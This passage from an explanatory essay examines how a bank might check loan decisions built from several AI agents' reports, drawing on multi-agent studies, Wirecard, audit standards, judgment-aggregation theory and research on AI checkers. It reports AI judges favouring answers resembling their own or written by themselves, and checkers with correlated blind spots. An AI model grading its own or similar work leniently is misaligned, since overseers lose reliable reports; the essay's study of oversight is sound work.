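| Independent | 63% | 17.2 | 24.1% |
| Decentralised | 52% | 7.8 | 11.2% |
| Centralised | 54% | 4.4 | 8.3% |
| Hybrid | 55% | 5.1 | Not given |

The factor of 17.2 in the table is an estimate, based on the amount of text the agents produced, of how much extra work their coordination failures caused. It does not mean that they gave seventeen times as many wrong answers, since independent teams failed 63% of tasks and single agents failed 53%, a ratio of about 1.2. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of coordination, the factor did not significantly predict performance.

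The last column, context omission, is more relevant to the importer. It means failing to use an established fact or relationship that the current step needs. It was much rarer in centralised teams than in independent ones, apparently because the orchestrator compared the agents' work before combining it. A bank's orchestrating agent that only pastes three findings into a summary would be no better than the final step of an independent team. The study's agents were also versions of the same few models with different roles, and all the models dated from 2025 or earlier. The financial tasks did not require combining a crime search with a product rule.

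An orchestrator can also make matters worse, because if it accepts a false statement, it can pass it to every specialist in the next round. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models a false claim as an infection that passes from agent to agent. In the model, the error spreads at first if β × ρ > δ, where β is how readily agents pass the claim on, δ is how readily they correct it, and ρ measures how closely the network connects them. The paper found that errors spread quickly when agents were highly connected or communicated through a hub, and more slowly in decentralised groups. This is compatible with the results of Kim and colleagues if a hub's effect depends mainly on whether it checks what it receives.

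### Facts that stay with one member of the group

Even a careful orchestrator can compare only what the specialists send it, and the financial-crime agent did not mention the shared director. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people since Stasser and Titus (1985) devised the hidden-profile task. Each member of a group receives some facts that everyone has and some that nobody else has. The common facts favour a wrong answer, while all the facts together point to the right one.

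People are bad at combining facts that are split among them. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) explains that groups bring up shared facts more often than private ones, and that members tend to mention facts supporting the option they already prefer. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis in which groups were significantly less likely to find the right answer when the facts were split among members than when every member had them all.

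In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave 65 such tasks to groups of language models. In one task, four agents must decide whether to send people across a bridge, through a tunnel or up a hill in an emergency. The facts that all four share make the hill look like a poor choice. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Each of these facts settles little alone, but the first two together rule out the bridge, and the other two count heavily against the tunnel. The shared director is a similar kind of fact, because it seems harmless until someone compares it with the list of debtors.

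Across 15 models, the groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.1% in groups and 98.1% alone with all the facts. Li and colleagues also tested people on three of the tasks. After discussion, 38.5% of their answers were correct, compared with 60.4% when they had all the facts from the start. On the same tasks, GPT-4.1 did better than the people when it had all the facts (73.3%) but worse when the facts had to be pooled through discussion (23.3%).

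Li and colleagues then used 18 of the tasks to find where the groups went wrong. GPT-4.1 groups normally solved 3.7% of these. When the researchers forced every agent to disclose everything in the first round, the figure rose to 92.6%, so the agents could combine the facts once they had them. Adding an agent that summarised the discussion raised it only to 24.1%, probably because a summary cannot contain what nobody has mentioned. In a separate test on three tasks, accuracy was 46.7% when the agents were told to share all their information. Larger groups also did worse, with discussion improving accuracy by 35 percentage points for three agents and by less than one point for seven.

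These percentages overstate how often ordinary work would go wrong, because the researchers kept a computer-generated task only if agents usually failed it with split information and usually solved it with complete information. Most business decisions also do not involve misleading shared facts. The models are at least a year old, but newer ones may have the same problem, since neither larger models nor better individual reasoning reliably improved group performance.

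Sending everything to the orchestrating agent is the obvious remedy, but it is harder with large records than in the experiments, where it meant sending a handful of facts. A sales ledger can have thousands of entries and a search log hundreds of names, most of them irrelevant. A person or a system has to select what to send, and doing that requires some idea of what matters in the other fields.

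A bank could avoid the selection by giving the whole file to one agent, which would then see the information about the director and the debtors together. The results from Li and colleagues support this, as does Kim and colleagues' finding that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could already do more than about 45% of the tasks. The case for splitting the work may therefore weaken as models improve. However, teams did much better than single agents on the financial questions, and a bank may have legal reasons to keep some financial-crime information away from the people and systems that handle the loan. A single agent with every fact available may also fail to ask the question that connects them.

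### Wirecard

Human institutions have made the same kind of mistake with far more at stake. Wirecard was a German payments company in the DAX 30, then Germany's main share index. On 22 June 2020 it announced that €1.9bn it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing, and it filed for insolvency within days. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU body that works with national regulators, reviewed how the German authorities had supervised Wirecard's accounts.

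Germany had two levels of supervision for company accounts. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private body, examined them first. BaFin, the state financial regulator, could ask FREP to examine a company and could take over if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work. Other authorities dealt with auditors, money laundering and crime. The table draws on ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), except for the entry on Bavaria, which comes from *Wirecard Newsletter 1* (2020) by Lothar Binding, a member of the German parliament.

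| Body | Its part of the case | What kept the parts separate |
|---|---|---|
| FREP | Wirecard's accounts | It depended on the company's cooperation and could not order a forensic examination |
| BaFin's accounting team | Requests for examinations, and takeover if FREP's work was in serious doubt | It knew little about FREP's work in progress and missed relevant press reports |
| Other BaFin teams | Market abuse and other supervision | The law barred BaFin from giving FREP supervisory information from these areas |
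| Audit Oversight Body | The conduct of auditors | It could not tell BaFin or FREP that an auditor had broken the rules unless there were concrete signs of misstated accounts |
| Bavarian state government | Suspected money laundering at the parent company | The authorities had classed Wirecard as a technology company, outside BaFin's remit |
| Public prosecutor | Possible crimes, with full forensic powers | It relied on BaFin and FREP to report suspicions, and both thought the threshold for doing so was high |

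Teams at BaFin knew of a complaint that should have raised concerns about Wirecard's accounting, but they did not pass it to the accounting team because they considered it relevant only to other teams. A person needs to know some accounting to judge whether a complaint matters to accountants. In the importer's case, the financial-crime agent was in the same position when it left the shared director in its log.

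BaFin and FREP also disagreed about their roles. BaFin asked FREP for an examination in February 2019, but did not require a progress report until after the accounting firm KPMG published a special investigation at the end of April 2020. BaFin believed that FREP had to report during an examination, whereas FREP's rules mentioned only the final result. Parliament's research service settled the point in BaFin's favour on 2 July 2020, after the company had collapsed. The threshold for notifying the prosecutor caused a similar delay. BaFin did so on 18 June 2020, once the auditor EY had told it that confirmations of the €1.9bn were false.

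Wirecard is an imperfect precedent because some of the separate work was itself poor. ESMA found that FREP's examination of the 2014 accounts lacked scepticism and should have paid more attention to important items such as trade receivables. Insurance Journal's *EY and Germany's Finance Minister Blamed for Oversight Failings in Wirecard Collapse* (2021) reports that a parliamentary inquiry also heavily criticised the auditors. It also says that BaFin's 2019 ban on short selling (betting that a share price will fall) lent credibility to Wirecard's claim that speculators were manipulating its shares.

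Divided information may not have been the main cause. Opposition members of the inquiry blamed a "siege mentality" for the authorities' failure despite many early signs of wrongdoing (Bloomberg Law, *German 'Siege Mentality' Blamed for Failures in Wirecard Scandal*, 2021). If officials believed that the company was under attack, they might have dismissed the warnings even with all of them in one file. ESMA doubted that wider powers would have guaranteed an earlier report to the prosecutor, and thought that a single organisation would struggle to uncover such a complex international fraud. It credited the discovery of the missing money to individuals, including journalists, who kept asking about apparent inconsistencies in Wirecard's accounts.

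## Dividing the review among several human experts

A manager who knows only lending could bring in people who know the other fields. An accountant could check the accounting report and an investigator the financial-crime report, while the manager keeps the product report. Each could then judge the underlying evidence from their own knowledge. Firms divided reviews this way long before they had AI agents, and auditors have detailed rules for it. But each expert can judge only part of the question, so the bank still has to decide how to combine their verdicts into one decision.

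### Experts who can only rule an answer out

A cardiologist may be unable to name a patient's disease but quite sure that it isn't heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use this kind of partial knowledge to estimate how often an AI system is right when no single expert can work out the right answers. Their method is a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided.

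This method needs questions with a fixed list of K possible answers, only one of them right, and an expert for each answer. For every question, the evaluator picks one expert at random and asks whether the answer in that expert's field is right. If the expert says yes, the evaluator knows the right answer, which the paper calls an ordinary label. If the expert says no, the evaluator knows only that this answer is wrong, which is a complementary label. Because the evaluator chose the expert at random, the rejected answer is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones.

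The AI system answers the same questions. Take only the questions where the expert said no, and let q be the share of them in which the AI gave the very answer that the expert rejected. If the AI is right, this cannot happen. If it is wrong, its answer is one of the K − 1 wrong options, so the chance that the expert rejected that one is 1 ÷ (K − 1). With A as the AI's accuracy, this gives:

q = (1 − A) ÷ (K − 1), and so A = 1 − (K − 1)q

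Yin and colleagues instead use r, the share of answers that avoid the rejected option. Their formula, (K − 1)r − (K − 2), gives the same result because r = 1 − q.

Suppose each question has four options, an expert said no on 1,000 questions, and 50 of those times the expert was rejecting the AI's answer. Then q is 5%, and the estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.05, or 85%. The standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to move an estimate, is 3 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000), or about 2.1 percentage points. If the experts had known the right answer to all 1,000 questions, the standard error would have been √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.1 points.

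The estimate from rejections is less precise because the formula triples any random error. To match the precision of full answers, the evaluator needs 1 + (K − 2) ÷ A times as many rejections, which is about 3.4 times as many in this example. This multiple rises steeply when there are many options and the AI's accuracy is low. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it is 71.

The evaluator would also collect some full answers, because an expert chosen at random from four is the right one a quarter of the time. About 1,333 questions would therefore produce 1,000 rejections and 333 confirmed answers. Yin and colleagues make a separate estimate from each group and average the two, giving more weight to the more precise one. In this example the combined standard error is about 1.4 points, compared with 1.0 if the experts had known the answer to all 1,333 questions. Experts who each know one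 field can thus measure the AI's accuracy nearly as well as people who know every field.

### What the experiments tested

Yin and colleagues first tested the method on standard multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly with GPT-5-nano, a small model from 2025. On questions from the American medical licensing examination, estimates from 300 rejections averaged 92.67%, compared with 92.66% from the complete answer key. On a general academic benchmark with ten options per question, estimates from rejections were much noisier, with a standard deviation of about 8 points, compared with 2.4 for the same number of full answers. Combining rejections with full answers usually brought the estimate closer to the answer-key figure. An exception was GPQA, a small set of very hard science questions, where the combined estimate was 65.1% and the answer-key figure was 59.5%.

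They then used two tasks in which each answer corresponds roughly to a field of expertise. In one, a model reads a Japanese company's financial report and names its industry from a list of 16. In the other, it reads a medical paper's abstract and picks the disease category. The figures below are estimates of the model's accuracy, with the average standard deviation within a run in brackets.

| Task | Full answers only | Rejections only | Both combined |
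|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports, 496 cases | 19.4% (±7.1) | 10.8% (±16.5) | 18.0% (±6.5) |
| Company reports, 3,269 cases | 21.7% (±2.9) | 26.6% (±5.9) | 22.6% (±2.6) |
| Medical abstracts | 70.4% (±1.0) | 68.8% (±1.1) | 69.7% (±0.7) |

With 496 company reports, the estimate from rejections alone is almost useless, as expected from the formula with 16 options and a weak model. It works much better on the medical abstracts. In both tests, the researchers generated every "no" from the answer key, without sector analysts or doctors. The experiments therefore confirm the arithmetic but do not show how reliably real experts can rule out options.

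Yin and colleagues also used rejections to improve AI systems. ADAS and AFlow are programs that design agent workflows by trying many designs and building on those that score well. The score is normally accuracy against known answers. When the researchers based the score on rejections instead, both programs still found workflows that beat the hand-designed ones on science, mathematics and medical questions. For the medical abstracts, ADAS produced a workflow that first lists the medical principles in the text and then uses that list to classify the paper.

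On the medical abstracts, ADAS reached 61.6% when it scored workflows by the raw share of answers that avoided rejection, and 67.8% when it used the corrected accuracy estimate. On GPQA the raw share did better, 47.2% to 42.4%. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the extra noise that the correction adds when signals are weak. But one score is a linear function of the other, so both rank workflows in the same order on the same cases. The gap must come from how the search uses the size of the scores, or from luck. The main comparison also reports whichever score performed better, which may slightly overstate the method's performance.

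### Why a bank could not simply copy this

The method depends on the evaluator choosing the expert at random, because that choice determines which option is tested. A bank would be tempted to let its experts see the AI's answer and decide for themselves which option to rule out. Suppose they then ruled out the AI's answer in two-thirds of the cases where it was wrong, instead of one-third. Rejections would rise from 50 to 100, and the AI's estimated accuracy would fall from 85% to 70%, even though its answers had not changed.

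For the same reason, mistaken rejections lower the estimate sharply. With four options, it falls by three points for every ten correct answers in 1,000 that an expert wrongly rejects. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be biased or unsure and that their fields may overlap, and they cite existing variants of the method that address some of these problems.

A bank's question is harder to fit into the format. The possible answers to the importer's request are yes and no, and neither belongs to a field. The bank could instead ask whether the file's main problem is in financial crime, the accounts or the product terms, or whether there is no problem. The investigator could then rule out financial crime, and the accountant could rule out the accounts. But a file may have two problems, which breaks the rule that only one answer is right. No single expert could confirm that there is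 no problem, because that would require knowledge of all three fields. The importer's actual problem, the director who links it to three of its customers, would not be on the list because it falls between the fields.

Yin and colleagues suggest software debugging as another use, since engineers who do not know the cause of a fault can still rule out their own component. This works if one component is at fault. But if two components each work as designed and the designs rest on conflicting assumptions about how the components interact, both engineers can truthfully clear their own part.

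The method also measures how well the AI system does over many cases, and does little to catch errors in any one of them. In the example with 1,000 questions, the experts rejected 50 of the AI's 150 wrong answers and missed the other 100. For a bank, the results are most useful as a track record, the kind of evidence that Goldman thought most useful to a novice. The manager could use them to judge how far to trust an agent in general. To catch the errors in one file, the bank needs experts who examine that file and somebody who knows what to do with their findings.

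### What auditors must establish about a specialist

An auditor of a property company must decide whether its buildings are worth what the company claims, but few auditors can value a building, so they may hire a valuer. International Standard on Auditing 620 (ISA 620) governs how auditors use the work of experts in fields other than accounting and auditing. Like the importer's manager, the auditor has to sign a conclusion that depends on someone else's knowledge.

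Masomo Msingi's *International Standard on Auditing 620 Using the Work of an Auditor's Expert* requires the auditor to evaluate whether an expert has the necessary "competence, capabilities and objectivity" before relying on them. For an outside expert, this includes asking about interests and relationships that could threaten their objectivity. The auditor must also understand the expert's field well enough to decide what work to ask for and to judge whether the result is adequate.

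Under the standard, an auditor can meet this last requirement without being able to do the valuer's work. An auditor who had that ability would hardly need a valuer. For example, an auditor can learn that a valuation depends on expected rents and a rate of return, and can ask where the valuer got both, without being able to choose the right rate for a warehouse in Leeds.

Once the report arrives, the auditor has to evaluate it. According to Ciferi's *What is an auditor's expert?*, a commentary on the standard, the expert provides evidence and the auditor evaluates it. In a longer guide, Ciferi warns that receiving a report is not the same as evaluating it. The steps listed there include challenging the assumptions and methods and testing whether the findings are consistent with other evidence. ISA 620 also requires auditors to look at the source data if the expert's work depends heavily on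 it. The table applies these tests to a valuer and to an accountant whom the bank asks to review the importer's receivables.

| Test | Property valuer | Accountant reviewing the importer |
|---|---|---|
| Competence and capability | Has valued this type of building and has time to visit it | Knows wholesale receivables and has time to open the documents |
| Objectivity | Has no stake in the property company | Has no lending target and did not write the agent's instructions |
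| Assumptions and methods | How soon would an empty floor find a tenant? | Are the retailers independent of the importer? |
| Source data | Is the list of leases complete? | Who supplied the delivery notes? |
| Fit with other evidence | Does the value agree with recent sales nearby? | Does anything the investigator found cast doubt on the buyers? |

The manager could ask every question in the right-hand column without any training in accounting. The question about independent retailers would probably have been enough to prevent the bank's mistake. If the accountant had been required to write down "I have assumed that the buyers are unconnected with the seller", the manager could have taken that assumption to the investigator, who could have looked up the directors.

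The rules on experts who fail the first two tests have become stricter. Auditors used to have to infer from ISA 620 that they could not use such a person's work. *Basis for Conclusions* (2026), published by the staff of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), explains that a new paragraph now prohibits it outright. The profession's ethics code had already gained explicit prohibitions in December 2024, but some commenters on the draft pointed out that not every country adopts the code. Others worried about small firms and places where experts are scarce. The IAASB answered that safeguards may still deal with threats to an expert's objectivity. It decided not to require outside experts to provide information in writing.

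If a bank had a similar rule and its only available accountant had never worked with trade receivables, it could not treat that person's approval as a check on the accounting report. The manager would have to find someone else or leave the request undecided.

Ciferi notes that an auditor who uses an expert remains fully responsible for the audit opinion, and an ordinary audit report does not mention the expert. American auditors follow separate rules, set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which also expects them to evaluate a specialist's data, assumptions and methods. Because auditors remain responsible, they have a strong personal reason to ask awkward questions. A manager would lack that reason if the accountant's signature were a complete excuse.

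Audits of large groups are even closer to the bank's arrangement. Different teams may audit a group's subsidiaries in different countries, while a group auditor gives the opinion on the whole. Under the revised standard for such audits, ISA 600, the group auditor directs and reviews the other teams' work and remains responsible for the opinion. The group auditor must also check the consolidation, which merges the subsidiaries' accounts into one set and removes their dealings with one another. If one subsidiary sells goods to another, both may record the sale correctly, but the group's accounts would be wrong to include it because the goods never left the group. No local team can find that error by checking its own subsidiary more carefully, so the standard makes the group auditor responsible for finding it.

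The precedent is imperfect because a valuer normally inspects the building, whereas a bank's accountant may see only what the accounting agent included in its report. Hardwig's chain of trust would then still end with the agent. The accountant's review adds evidence only if the accountant opens at least some of the invoices.

### Putting the experts in one room

Auditors mostly collect their experts' findings one at a time, but hospitals often bring the experts together. At a cancer multidisciplinary meeting, the surgeon, oncologist, radiologist and pathologist discuss the same patient and try to agree on a treatment. If the pathologist has doubts about a tissue sample, the surgeon hears them before deciding whether to operate and can ask how serious they are. In a separate written report, the pathologist might reduce those doubts to a phrase that the surgeon overlooks.

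A bank could hold such a meeting for its larger or more unusual requests. If the investigator mentioned the shared director, even in passing, the lender would very likely react. But the investigator might not mention it. Experiments by Li and colleagues showed that people often fail to pool what each of them knows, even in discussion. The chair would need to ask each expert what they had found that was not in their report, including things that seemed unimportant.

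Meetings also produce disagreements, so the bank needs a rule for deciding when the accountant and the investigator give different answers. The usual rule is a majority vote.

### When the votes do not add up

Suppose a bank raises a customer's cap only if the invoices are genuine and the debts are spread widely enough. Three reviewers consider both conditions.

| Reviewer | Are the invoices genuine? | Are the debts well spread? | Raise the cap? |
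|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Yes | No | No |
| Accountant | No | Yes | No |
| Lender | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions for raising the cap and still refuses to raise it. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found this problem in courts with several judges, where it became known as the doctrinal paradox. In their example, two of three judges think there was a valid contract and two think the defendant's conduct would breach such a contract, but only one thinks both and would hold the defendant liable. The defendant wins if the court counts votes on the outcome but loses if it counts them on each issue.

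*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives a more extreme case. A company's employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety guard. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three employees rejects a different one of these points, so each point has a two-to-one majority even though all three employees oppose the sacrifice. A bank that counted its reviewers' votes separately on each point could approve a loan that every reviewer would have refused.

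List and Pettit prove that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. They consider any procedure that turns the members' judgments into a group judgment and meets three conditions:

- it works for every possible combination of consistent individual judgments;
- it gives every member the same weight;
- it treats every proposition in the same way, so that the group's verdict on each depends only on who accepts it.

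No such procedure can guarantee that the group's judgments will be complete and consistent and include everything that follows from them. The table above shows why for three reviewers. Exactly two of them support each of the statements "the invoices are genuine", "the debts are well spread" and "at least one of these is false". A procedure that gives every reviewer the same weight and treats every statement alike must therefore accept or reject all three. If it accepts them, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects them, the group holds that the invoices are not genuine and the debts are not well spread, but also that neither statement is false.

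List and Pettit describe four workable ways for a group to escape this problem, each of which requires giving something up. The members can talk until their views are closer together, though this isn't guaranteed to work. They can put one person in charge. They can vote only on the underlying points and accept whatever conclusion follows. Or they can adopt a conclusion only when it has unusually strong support, and otherwise leave the matter open.

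Leaving the matter open may suit a bank, though it would stop many other groups from acting. If the reviewers fail to agree, the importer's cap stays at £2m while somebody looks further. List and Pettit cite a result that requiring a supermajority of more than (k − 1) ÷ k prevents contradictions when a group votes on k propositions. With two conditions and a conclusion, k is three, so more than two-thirds of the reviewers must agree, which means all of them on a panel of three.

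### Who should vote on what

Voting on the underlying points also helps a regulated firm because it leaves a record of the reasons. A customer, auditor or regulator can challenge the finding on the invoices without guessing why each reviewer said no. Whether it also produces better decisions depends on how good the reviewers are.

In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz compare the two kinds of vote mathematically. In their model, a candidate deserves a permanent university post only if both teaching and research are good enough. Every voter has the same chance of judging each point correctly, and voters make their mistakes independently. The table applies their formulas to three reviewers of loan requests. Half of the requests meet each condition.

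| Each reviewer's accuracy on each point | What the vote must get right | Vote on the points | Vote on the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Both points | 80% | 70% |
| 80% | Only the decision | 90% | 89% |
| 60% | Both points | 42% | 30% |
| 60% | Only the decision | 71% | 73% |

Bovens and Rabinowicz prove that voting on the points is always more likely to reach the right decision for the right reasons. If only the decision matters, voting on the request itself can do better when there are few voters, when they are not very competent, or when few requests deserve approval. This kind of vote more often reaches a correct refusal through mistaken judgments about the points. In the last row of the table, it wrongly approves 9% of all requests, compared with 14.5% for the vote on the points, but wrongly refuses 17.6%, compared with 14.5%. A lender that loses far more on a bad loan than it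 earns on a good one might accept more wrong refusals in return for fewer wrong approvals.

The assumption that everyone is equally good at every point does not fit the importer's reviewers. Suppose the accountant judges ledgers correctly 95% of the time, while the investigator and the lender are each right 60% of the time. If all three vote on the ledger and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right only about 82% of the time, which is worse than the accountant alone, because the other two sometimes outvote the accountant when the accountant is right. If the bank faces two such questions, each with one good judge, majority votes get both right about 67% of the time. Asking only the expert on each question raises that to about 90%.

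In *Group knowledge and group rationality*, List calls this a "distributed premise-based procedure". Each person votes only on the points they specialise in, and the group derives its conclusion from those votes. The procedure avoids the paradox by dropping two requirements, that members have equal weight and that propositions be treated equally. Dropping them matters little in a bank, where nobody expects the investigator to have an equal say on accounting.

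This procedure suits cases where the firm can list in advance the points a decision depends on, has at least one expert on each, and can be confident that those points together determine the decision. Lending rules often come close to meeting these conditions.

However, the result depends heavily on who chooses the points to vote on. List shows this with a committee of experts on air pollution. It can vote on whether pollution exceeds a certain level, whether that level would cause more disease, and whether residents face a higher risk of disease. With the same individual opinions, the committee concludes that the risk is higher if it votes on the first two questions and derives the third, but that it is not higher if it votes on the first and third. The choice of specialists also matters, particularly if each point has only one specialist and nobody can outvote a bad one. Bovens and Rabinowicz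 add that people can vote strategically, for example by rejecting a point they believe to be true to block a conclusion they dislike.

### Three approvals for the importer

The importer's file would pass under all these arrangements, even a rule of unanimity, if each expert checked only the report in front of them. Each report is correct on its own terms, so all three experts would say yes and there would be no paradox to resolve.

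A good accountant might still ask who the retailers were, and a curious investigator might wonder why one name had come up four times. But the bank would be relying on them to do more than it asked, and a busy expert who is sent one report to confirm has little reason to do so.

In the earlier example, four reports and an imperfect merging step left about 73% of files free of error. Suppose that an expert checks each report and corrects four errors out of five. The reports are then right 99% of the time instead of 95%, and the share of error-free files rises to about 86%. For many firms, this large improvement would justify the experts' time. But most of the remaining errors come from the merging step, which none of the experts checks.

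List's point about the choice of questions explains the gap, which is that the bank did not ask any of its experts whether the debtors were independent of one another and of the importer. The question is easy to answer once somebody asks it, because the investigator has the directors' names and the lender knows how a group of connected debtors affects the limit. But neither of them is responsible for asking it, and adding a fourth expert to the panel would not make anyone responsible.

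The bank therefore has to give somebody that job, as ISA 600 does with the consolidation. This person needs to see all the reports and the facts the agents left out of them, know what each expert has assumed, and be able to send questions from one expert to another. They do not need to be the bank's best accountant or investigator. The importer's manager could do it, but only if the bank makes clear that the task is to examine how the findings fit together, and allows enough time for it. A bank that has only just started to combine its agents' reports would not yet have a list of common problems for the manager to check, whereas group auditors know where to look because their profession learned long ago that sales between subsidiaries cause trouble.

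## Using other AI systems to check the work

Experts are expensive, so a bank that handles thousands of files a year cannot send every one to an accountant and an investigator. It could instead have other AI systems check the files, since they can read every invoice and every line of a search log, which no manager has time to do. The simplest arrangement is to give several systems the same file and see whether they agree.

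### What five matching opinions are worth

Goldman used probabilities to show that a second opinion adds nothing if its author copied the first. AI checkers seldom copy each other outright, but their errors are often correlated, so they tend to be wrong about the same cases. The correlation r is 0 if their mistakes are independent and 1 if they always make mistakes together.

A formula from survey statistics converts n correlated opinions into the number of independent ones they are worth. Suppose n checkers each give a file a risk score, and chance errors give each score a variance of s². Averaging n independent scores reduces the variance to s² ÷ n. If every pair of checkers has correlation r, averaging reduces it only to s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n. The bank would get the same variance by averaging this many independent scores:

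n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five checkers with a correlation of 0.6 are therefore worth 5 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.5 independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1 ÷ r, where r is the correlation. A hundred such checkers are worth about 1.7 independent ones. If the bank could reduce the correlation to 0.1, its five checkers would be worth about 3.6. The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide to majority votes.

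### What repeated checks leave behind

A bank could also use a checker as a filter and let a conclusion through only if it passes. If 10% of combined conclusions are wrong and the checker catches 70% of the errors, 3% of all conclusions are wrong and undetected. But if the checker cannot detect half of the errors and catches 70% of the rest, the undetected errors are 5% plus 1.5%, or 6.5% of all conclusions. Running the same check again cannot bring that figure below 5%.

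Most checkers probably fall between having no blind spots and being blind to half of all errors. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) gives a formula for checkers that find some errors harder to catch than others. The errors that survive the first check are mostly the hard ones, so each later check catches a smaller share of those that remain. The table applies this to the bank's 10%. The middle column uses Han's formula with a correlation of 0.3 between one check and the next.

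| Number of checks | Wrong and undetected: independent checks | Correlation of 0.3 | Blind to half of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 1.5% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 0.5% | 5.0% |

After five checks, a bank that assumed independence would expect about one undetected error in 4,000 conclusions, but with a correlation of 0.3 it would have about one in 200. Testing a single check would not reveal this difference, since both columns of the table start at 3%. Each check may also reject some sound conclusions, which the table leaves out.

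Han's results are mathematical, and he tested them only on simulated data. They do suggest that a bank should measure its checker on mistakes its own agents have made, because mistakes invented for the test may be much easier to catch. Han cites a study in which 14 open models left 64.5% of their own errors in place when they checked their work, although they could catch the same errors when these came from outside.

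### How alike the mistakes are

A checking model from another developer may still make the same mistakes as the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on a public leaderboard that had answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options.

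Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. A bank that buys its agent from one supplier and its checker from another might therefore be buying two nearly identical models.

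A checker is also too lenient towards models similar to itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have made the same mistake. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine models judged other models' written answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The researchers also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

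In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Restricting the panel to one model per family did not help.

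Some of those errors are debatable, because Kohli counted a model as wrong when it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and many of the sentences were ambiguous. But a second task with fixed answers gave a similar figure, 2.0 independent judges. When the panel's vote was split, its majority was right only 63% of the time. A bank could therefore treat a split among its checkers as a reason to look more closely, but it should not treat unanimity as proof.

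Other recent results are more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) is closer to a bank's situation because its models checked work that agents had done. It found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. How encouraging this is depends on how often the models were wrong. If two independent checkers each err on 30% of cases, they would both be wrong by chance on about 18% of the cases that at least one gets wrong. If each errs on 10%, that overlap falls to about 5%. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used agreement between models to choose among candidate answers to reasoning problems, and found it a useful signal even with a panel of very strong models.

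A bank still has good reason not to let a model check its own work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers to medical questions about images without knowing which model had written them. They were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own, even after the researchers accounted for how lenient each model was and how plausible each error was. A different model is therefore a better checker than the same one, but the bank would need to test both on its own files to learn how much better.

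### Asking for criticism

In AI critique, a second system looks for faults in the work and explains what each one is, where it is and why it matters. The manager then judges these criticisms instead of searching the whole file. A checker that returns only "agree" or "disagree" gives the manager nothing to examine. Critique is meant to help because recognising a fault is often easier than finding it. For example, a manager who would never have thought to look for a duplicated invoice can see that two invoices have the same number when they are side by side.

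*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested AI review with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that one model had written. Two reviews by fresh sessions of that model found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by another developer's model raised this to 56.7%. The gain may have come from the outside model being a better reviewer, because the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model. A cheap outside model did no better than the original.

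These figures are uncertain because Song worked alone and the records are incomplete. He excluded one set of reviews because he could not confirm that the records were unedited output, and the other same-model reviews also lack their raw output. Even the mixed pair missed more than 40% of the errors, so a review that found no errors would be weak evidence that a file was sound.

A long list can also cause problems. In an earlier experiment by Song, a second round of review by the same model raised the number of false alarms by 62% without finding more of the errors. The lending manager would need an accountant to dismiss a false alarm about when the importer should have recorded a sale. Critique is therefore most useful to a non-expert when the critic must point to something the non-expert can check, such as a date, a name or a missing document.

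### Breaking a conclusion into parts

Decomposition makes this a general rule. The system breaks its conclusion into smaller claims and keeps dividing those until each is simple enough for a person to check. "The receivables are genuine" might become a claim about each retailer, then about each invoice, then "this delivery note has the same date and quantity as this order". The manager can check that last claim without knowing any accounting. If the small claims are true and the rules for combining them are right, the conclusion is true.

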